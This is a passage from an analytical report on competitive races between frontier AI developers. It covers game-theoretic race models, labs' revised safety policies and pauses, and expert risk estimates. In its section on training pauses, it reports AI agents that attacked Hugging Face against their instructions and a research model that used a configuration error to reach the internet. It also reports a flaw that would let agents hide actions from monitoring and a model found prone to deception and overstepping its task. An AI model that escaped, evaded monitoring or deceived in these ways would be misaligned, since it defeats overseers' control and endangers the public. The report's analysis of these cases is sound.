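or s = 1 if the formula gives a number above 1. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues report. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and run a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose s = 0.2 and run an 80% chance.

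Both teams would be better off if both were completely safe, but a team that made the change alone would be worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two teams at e = 1, the payoff is half the chance that the AI is safe, so each team gets 0.25 in the race and would get 0.5 if both were completely safe. A team that switched to complete safety on its own would win only one time in eight, and its payoff would fall to 0.125.

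In the model, precautions only slow a team down, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. Rivalry therefore accounts for the entire 50%. Real precautions also cost money, and the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. Teams don't bear that harm themselves, so they would choose even less safety.

Two teams would also choose complete safety if μ rose to 2 or if enmity, e, fell to 0.5. μ depends on the technology, so nobody has much control over it, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring lines of research where teams gain little by being reckless. Enmity is easier to change. Teams could share discoveries or merge, or the winner could promise to share its profits, which is the idea behind a windfall clause.

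### What the teams know about each other

In this model, teams are less careful when they know where they stand. The table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
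| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When every team knows every team's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose s = 0.5, the second team could win with any safety level below 0.2, and it would choose one. If the leader chooses s = 0.3, the second team could overtake it only with a safety level below zero, which is impossible. The leader therefore chooses s = 0.3, and a team with a very small lead takes hardly any precautions.

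When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. With many teams, the winner will probably be a capable one that didn't have to cut safety much, so adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (high μ).

Later work found that information about rivals can reduce danger as well as increase it, depending on how close the race turns out to be. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states racing to use a dangerous military technology. It finds that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but have a reason to compete harder when they discover they are close.

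### When everyone underestimates the danger

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams know the true chance of disaster. The following variation, which is this report's own, assumes that all the teams underestimate it.

Let the teams believe that the danger is only k times its true size, where k is between 0 and 1. A team with safety s then thinks the chance of disaster is k(1 − s), and the chance of success is 1 − k(1 − s). If it cuts its safety by ε, it thinks it gains ε × e[1 − k(1 − s)]/μ from the better chance of winning. It thinks the cut costs only kε/n in extra danger. Setting the two equal gives

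s = μ/(ne) − (1 − k)/k,

with s = 0 if the formula gives a negative number. When k = 1 the second term disappears and the original result returns.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 underestimate the danger by a fifth (k = 0.8), safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The true risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%, but the teams think it is 60%. Safety falls this much because underestimating the danger makes winning look more valuable and cutting corners look less risky.

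If the teams put the danger at two-thirds of its true size or less, they take no precautions. With five teams, this happens even when they put it at five-sixths. A team without rivals would still choose complete safety as long as it saw any danger at all, so in this model misjudging the danger does harm only when teams are racing. This result assumes that precautions are free for a team that isn't racing. If they cost money, a monopolist that underestimated the danger would also take too few.

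### Which assumptions matter

The model's most basic assumption is that precautions slow a team down. Some safety work makes an AI system more reliable and so easier to sell, and a company gains nothing by cutting that work. But the argument depends only on some precautions doing less for a company's speed than other uses of the same money.

Being first must also be worth a lot, which Askell and colleagues admit may not be true of AI. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some markets they do better than the pioneer. AI companies may also be competing to stay ahead rather than to reach a particular goal. Even then, they could gain from cutting safety, especially if the leaders were close together.

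This argument depends on the teams sharing the danger. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a different model, in which only the unsafe player risks a disaster and can lose what it has won so far. This fits a product failure that ruins one company, and the risk gives that company a reason to be careful. But people may act unsafely even when the danger is only to themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players competed in pairs and could make risky choices that sped them up but added to their own risk. Players who fell behind took more unsafe actions.

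That result agrees with the version of the 2013 model in which weaker teams take more risks, but not with every later model. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, finds that a state that is behind will leave a risky technology alone until it catches up, if it is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader. So it is unclear whether leaders or followers are more likely to be reckless.

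The 2013 model also gives each team a single choice that it can't revise, whereas real companies watch each other for years and can change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge.

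Each firm in this model can respond to the other, so a firm that slows down may get its rival to slow down too. Whether that works depends on how dangerous it is to move faster than the other firm.

- If the danger is low, either firm does better by racing whatever the other does, so they can't keep to a safe pace.
- If the danger is moderate, they may race or keep to a safe pace together, and either pattern can sustain itself.
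- If the danger is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example of moderate danger, two firms that start out even would each get a payoff of 0.40 if both kept to the safe pace and about 0.345 if both raced. But a firm that slows down against a rival that always races gets less than if it had raced from the start. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If each expects the other to race, both will race and be worse off.

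Misjudging the risk matters here too, because firms act on the danger they perceive. In the same example, the danger is 0.9, within the moderate range of 0.5 to 1. If the risk stayed the same however far the firms got ahead of safety knowledge, and they believed it was half its true size, they would act as if it were 0.45. That is below the moderate range, so cooperation would be impossible even though the true danger was high enough to support it.

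Fudenberg and Koh also looked at what happens when a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices, and the more it gains by cheating. If the danger is moderate and has a low enough ceiling, the firms can keep to the safe pace only when the delay is short. In the 2013 finding, by contrast, ignorance made the teams safer, because teams with one irrevocable choice use information to work out how much safety they can drop. Firms that can respond to each other also use it to catch a rival exceeding the safe pace. Frontier developers test models internally before releasing them and make new decisions all the time, so the later model is closer to their situation.

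### How much of the shortfall comes from rivalry

In the working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tried to separate the effect of rivalry from that of the externality. Gan considered three laboratories approaching the point at which AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but delays profits.

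Gan then asked how much another month of delay would have to reduce the danger for a laboratory to accept the delay. Danger here means the monthly hazard of catastrophe, added up over the whole period.

| Who decides, and what they take into account | Reduction needed to accept one more month |
|---|---|
| All three under a common rule | 0.25% |
| One laboratory that ignores the danger it adds for the others | 0.75% |
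| The same laboratory, also competing for the market | 8.3% |

The race in this example takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress would take 69 months and carry about a 6% chance.

These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Gan took the 75% from an earlier scenario, assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, and then set the strength of competition to produce that result. So the paper can't show that competition is this strong, but it does show that if laboratories are racing that fast, impatience and the externality alone can't explain it. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% instead of 75%, the competing laboratory would need a reduction of only 1.7%. Competition's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule would fall from 65% to 44%, averaged over two ways of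 calculating it, so the externality accounts for more of the problem when the danger is smaller.

The externality in this calculation includes only the laboratories' effects on one another. The common rule would maximize the three laboratories' combined profit, without including anyone else's losses. The public might want to go even slower if it counted its own losses.

Competition can also cancel part of the benefit of safety work. When Gan raised the share of computing power that each laboratory had to spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories responded to the lower danger by raising the share they spent on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell only to about 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would have been about 4%.

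### When companies can cooperate

Askell and colleagues set out the conditions for avoiding the race with a simple game between two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. Let a company's payoff be *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it is careless, and *d* if both are careless. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will be careful, it should be careful when

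pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose each company gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its rival gets 12. Both companies prefer 10 to 4, but each does better by being careless whatever the other does. Trust can't help, because even a company certain that its rival would be careful could get 12 by being careless. Now suppose a penalty takes 3 from any careless company, leaving it with 9 if its rival is careful and 1 if not. A company should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. The companies still need to trust each other, but that trust can now lead them to be careful.

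Customers could penalize unsafe companies if they can see which products are unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race between two teams that divide the market's benefit according to their speed. If an unsafe team is found out, nobody adopts its product and it gets nothing. An unsafe team that is twice as fast as its rival takes two-thirds of the benefit in each round instead of half. A one-in-four chance of exposure would cancel that gain, not counting the money the team saves on precautions and any final prize. For frontier AI, the chance of exposure may be low because customers know so little about the models.

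Liability can also impose the penalty, by making a careless company pay for the harm it causes. Regulators can fine careless companies or forbid the careless option. Both approaches work only if a court or regulator can tell who was careless, and a fine imposed after a catastrophe is too late to prevent it.

Companies also have more reason to cooperate if they would share the losses from a disaster, because that lowers *d*. Similarly, across the three ranges in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation gets easier as the danger to both firms grows. But the companies have to agree roughly where the danger begins. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted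 it to succeed. AI developers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous, so they may have the same difficulty.

Trust matters most when a company would lose a lot by being the only careful one. In Gan's example, one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule while the other two choose their own pace. Those two cut the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three adopted the same restraint. A company can therefore give up most of its chance of winning and still leave the public in great danger, which makes the sacrifice hard to justify to investors.

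Companies can build trust more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, since one that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. Askell and colleagues warn that this breaks down if AI advances so fast that one company can gain a decisive lead, because the race then becomes more like a single round. They also point out that carelessness is rarely as clear-cut as in the game, since companies can invest more or less in safety and may neglect it without meaning to. If an agreement to be careful is vague about what it requires, its members may not be able to tell whether a rival has broken it.

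## What companies did when safety and competition conflicted

In theory, companies in a close race give up some safety to stay in it. The public record only partly shows whether frontier developers do this. Between April 2025 and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety frameworks to account for competitors, but they also held back models and interrupted training.

Some of the cautious episodes count against premise 3 more than others. A company that pauses after an accident may only be fixing what went wrong, and a pause that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of what a company would give up. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether outsiders could confirm that the company did what it said, and on how long the restraint lasted.

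### Safety rules that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. In the post announcing it, OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

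OpenAI attached four conditions to the adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks really had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

This has a sensible rationale. Once one company has released a system that helps people build weapons, a second one may add little danger. Strict safeguards on the second would then drive away customers without preventing much harm.

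But suppose three companies adopt the same clause. One releases a dangerous system with weak safeguards, and the other two weaken their own safeguards until they are only slightly better than the first company's. The least careful company has then set the standard for all three. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the condition.

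Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day. The clause shows that OpenAI thought competition might one day justify weaker safeguards, but it only permits such a change and isn't evidence that OpenAI ever made one. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly, so outsiders would at least know about it.

OpenAI also began to rely more on automated evaluations, partly to speed up product development, although it said it hadn't abandoned testing by people. Fortune reported that the company had switched from mandatory to voluntary testing of whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Faster testing is weak evidence of race pressure, because even a company under no such pressure would adopt a more efficient test. The switch to voluntary testing is harder to explain by efficiency, but OpenAI may have thought that the risk didn't belong in a framework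 about catastrophes.

The framework has lasted. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic made a bigger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023 and originally set out capability levels and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In Anthropic's original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up.

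Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge to pause. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would be tempted, and a pledge to pause is meant to protect a company from competitive temptation in the same way.

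This is the clearest evidence for premise 3, because Anthropic weakened a safety commitment without an accident forcing it to, and named competition as a reason. In the game between careful and careless companies, Anthropic expected to be the only careful one.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned from more than two years of using the policy and wanted to keep what worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published risk reports, outside review of those reports and a roadmap for safety work. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The public may therefore learn more about what Anthropic is doing but has less assurance about how it will act if its safeguards fall behind.

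Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. One could defend Anthropic's honesty by replying that a pledge it would have abandoned under pressure was never worth much, and that it was better to say so in advance. But anyone who makes this defense also concedes that voluntary pledges fail when keeping them would put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

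Anthropic can also change the policy at any time. The first version lasted about thirteen months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions issued between version 3.0 and 8 July 2026, or about one every five weeks. Some of these revisions may have been minor or have strengthened the policy, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely much on a policy that could change next month.

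### Models held back

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

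This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a commercial advantage for safety. Anthropic said it waited because of what the model could do, so it wasn't reacting to an accident. Most of the people it was protecting were bystanders, since an attacker with a powerful hacking tool can break into organisations that have never bought anything from Anthropic. A company that cared only about its customers would have had less reason to wait.

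This episode is easier to verify than a pause in training because outsiders could see that the model wasn't on general sale. They couldn't verify Amodei's estimate of the lost lead. By his count, Anthropic held back for about four months, until it released Fable 5 to the public.

The episode also fits the 2013 race model, in which the leader can be as cautious about safety as its lead allows. Anthropic believed it was several months ahead and used some of that time to be cautious. If a rival had been two weeks behind, the same decision would have lost Anthropic first place. So the Mythos release shows that developers don't always put speed first, but a company whose caution depends on the size of its lead may still choose less safety than the public would.

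OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is less informative, because the company might have done the same if it had cared only about profit. OpenAI did give up a planned product, and it acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. But those tests had found the model prone to deception and to overstepping its task, which would make it a bad product as well as a dangerous one. After a summer of security incidents, another failure would also have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

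### Pauses in training

OpenAI paused model training at least twice in 2026, both times after something had gone wrong. The first pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

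In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

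A company whose models have escaped has selfish reasons to stop and find out how, because its own systems and reputation are at risk. These pauses are therefore little evidence of what OpenAI would do for the public's sake alone. A short pause can still be useful, since 11 days were enough to find several real holes. OpenAI could have run the same exercise before the September incident. Competitive pressure may be why it didn't, but it may also not have realised how weak its defences were.

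Outsiders could see little of this. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

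Anthropic's delay at the end of 2026 looks different, because the company says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from Amodei's November essay. Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. It planned to spend the extra time mainly on protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and improving its alignment.

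Sceptics asked how anyone could verify the claim. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought a false claim this public would bring out a whistleblower.

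Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering supports the claim better. In October, it told prospective investors that the company had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to improve protection against theft. As Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something, though only the company knows what it would have done otherwise.

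The cost is just as hard to estimate. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because the prospectus had already mentioned it and index funds had to buy the shares that day as Anthropic joined several stock indexes. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. A delay in pretraining affects products released months later, so any loss of customers would show up well into 2027.

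WPXI reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the company itself would judge whether it had made enough progress.

The delay should be judged against how fast Anthropic was moving. On 5 November METR published an assessment based on about 11 weeks of internal company data and interviews with employees. It estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and thought much of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

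METR was cautious about this result. The speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Anthropic also redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His explanation is plausible, but it means that competition also limits what the public can learn about how fast companies are developing AI.

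If the estimate is right, Anthropic could do in six months what used to take a year. Even stopping all its work for six weeks would stretch that to only about seven and a half months. Anthropic postponed only one stage of training for one model, so the delay reduced the speedup but came nowhere near cancelling it.

### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

People inside the companies have explained this pattern by saying that one company can't do much by slowing down alone. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said this by the time Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, according to Semafor. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees across the industry made a similar case in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

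According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), the letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, all from people at companies building frontier models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms. By 2 August the count was 1,324, and Willison (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories, who also include Amodei.

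The signatories asked for less than the slowdown some headlines described. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, governments would use these tools only if a slowdown became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

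Critics accused the signatories of seeking regulation that would favour their own companies, showing off their virtue, and being naive about China. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also reports the more basic complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself.

That complaint is fair to the industry as a whole but less fair to any one company. If all the developers stopped, they would need no help from Washington. But a single developer that stops still faces whatever its rivals build, and in Gan's example most of the danger remained despite its restraint. Most of the people who signed have even less power, since they can't set their own company's pace, let alone the industry's.

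On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The July incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, with the same disregard for its instructions, could cause catastrophic damage.

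He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Current models show many of the behaviours that researchers need to study. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the risk, as long as developers spent it on alignment.

His plan has three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step. Outside evaluators would make a promise to slow down easier to verify, but they don't slow development themselves. The parts of the plan that would make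 Anthropic give up its lead all depend on other companies or governments.

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is the same logic as in the race models. He also says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to start setting standards together voluntarily because laws take time.

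Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes him as saying that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk committed to no policy in his reply, and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

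Altman's quick promise supports Amodei's idea of a "race to the top". But it spread a practice that takes little time away from training, so it's weak evidence that more time-consuming ones would spread as easily. Mowshowitz (2026) raises a deeper problem in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. By competing to build the most powerful AI, Anthropic encourages its rivals both to copy its safety practices and to go faster. If its practices aren't good enough, the combined effect could be harmful. He adds that a company could set the same good example while in second place.

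In his November essay, Amodei said Anthropic would unilaterally wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable, as Lotz reports. Amodei called the wait an experiment and exempted alignment and security research. He also asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches.

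The required wait would thus be four to six times as long as the one Anthropic imposed on itself. The difference is a rough measure of race pressure, because it compares what the same company thinks appropriate with and without a guarantee that its rivals will do the same. It is imprecise because Anthropic may lengthen its own wait once it knows how well the idea works, and because people proposing a law often ask for more than they expect to get.

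The 14 days, the six-week delay and the long restriction on Mythos also show that one company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks or months, so the insiders' claim is too strong if taken literally. Anthropic did so while remaining among the leaders, and when it was about to become, or had just become, a public company with shareholders to satisfy. But it couldn't make the others slow down, and it has refused to go much further without them. In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

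RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, used rough numbers to show how a frightened company could reasonably keep developing AI. In the example, Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds the most powerful AI, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped alone, the rival would build it instead, making a good outcome less likely.

The calculation assumes the rival would carry on regardless, which Anthropic could reasonably have believed in 2026. It also assumes Anthropic is the safer builder, and every other developer can believe the same about itself. If three companies each put their own chance of success at 80% and the others' at 60%, none will stop alone, even if they all think slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%.

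## Companies' beliefs about the risk, and how far expertise earns deference

Those three companies see the danger and keep going because of one another. A company might also keep going because it sincerely thinks the danger is small. Outsiders may not be able to tell these cases apart, since both kinds of company will release models quickly and spend too little on safety. But the two cases call for different remedies.

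Suppose an agreement to slow down would cost each member $2 billion in delayed revenue, and an AI disaster would cost each member $100 billion. A company that thinks the slowdown would cut the chance of disaster by five percentage points expects to avoid $5 billion in losses, so it should sign if the agreement binds its rivals too. A company that thinks the slowdown would cut the chance by only one point expects to avoid $1 billion, so it has no reason to sign even if everyone else is guaranteed to comply.

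The unconvinced company might sign anyway to please customers or regulators, but it would have reason to look for loopholes. If it stays out, the others still have to race against it. Someone would have to persuade it with evidence or bind it by law. Its misjudgement would also make the race more dangerous, as in the variation on the 2013 model.

Jacob Coxon drew a similar distinction when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. This is one man's impression of colleagues he had just left, but few people have worked at both companies.

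### What leaders and staff have said

Coxon also claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He said this was not a marketing stunt. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private.

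Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was his personal one and that he considers the risk from today's models low.

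Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he objected to a single figure such as 10% because it "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". He thinks the chance of disaster is very low if the industry takes the right path but could be above 10% if it takes the wrong one. DNA India's *Can AI threaten human survival?* also quotes his warning that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge of the technology.

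OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the times call for "extreme caution". In September Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. By November Christiano was telling an audience that there was "maybe" a 20% chance that misaligned AI would leave them dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year. If companies built AI as fast as they could, he said, the chance of an AI takeover would be comparable to a coin flip. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, asks why somebody who believes this would stay on the board.

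Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calls that figure absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of UK AISI, puts it at about 50%. Both spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Irving's figure is a rough one. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports that he spent years saying only that the risk was between 10% and 90%, then decided that the honest thing was to give the midpoint.

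Other people in the industry have dismissed the danger. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, believes the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). In the days of GPT-3, the blog Astral Codex Ten recalled that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had once called it "irresponsible" to warn people about existential risk. He may have changed his mind since.

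These people's estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, and Christiano about death, enslavement or serious disruption within one year. Palisade also found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented among them. Still, senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly called the danger serious, so it is hard to argue that those companies neglect safety because nobody there believes in the risk.

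A company can accept that the risk is high and still act as if it were low. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but argued that as it rises, humanity becomes more likely to rally and prevent a catastrophe. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), from If Anyone Builds It, calls this an egregious case of expecting somebody else to solve the problem. If Pichai relies on that response when he decides how fast Google should move, he will see less urgency in an agreement to slow down than his own estimate of the danger suggests.

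### Researchers inside and outside the companies

The largest surveys of AI researchers cover the field as a whole. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published at six leading venues and received answers in December 2024. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. About a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that only about a tenth of those invited responded, and that the survey probably under-represents frontier developers because they now publish less at those venues. For the previous round, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to respond, and found similar response rates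 in most groups. That check misses people who are never invited because they no longer publish at those venues.

Field's survey of 111 experts reports results for industry and academia separately. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so the 0.3 gap between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. Safety researchers differed much more from everyone else, although they were also a small group and most came from a single AI safety fellowship.

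Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that helps build its own successors. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to this, and all of them said their companies regularly discussed it. Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

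The two results are compatible because they concern different people and different beliefs. An engineer at an ordinary software company works in industry but knows little about Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone can also expect AI to become extremely powerful without expecting a catastrophe. So anyone who wants to defer to "the industry" has to decide whose judgement to trust, and on which question.

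### The case for deferring to developers

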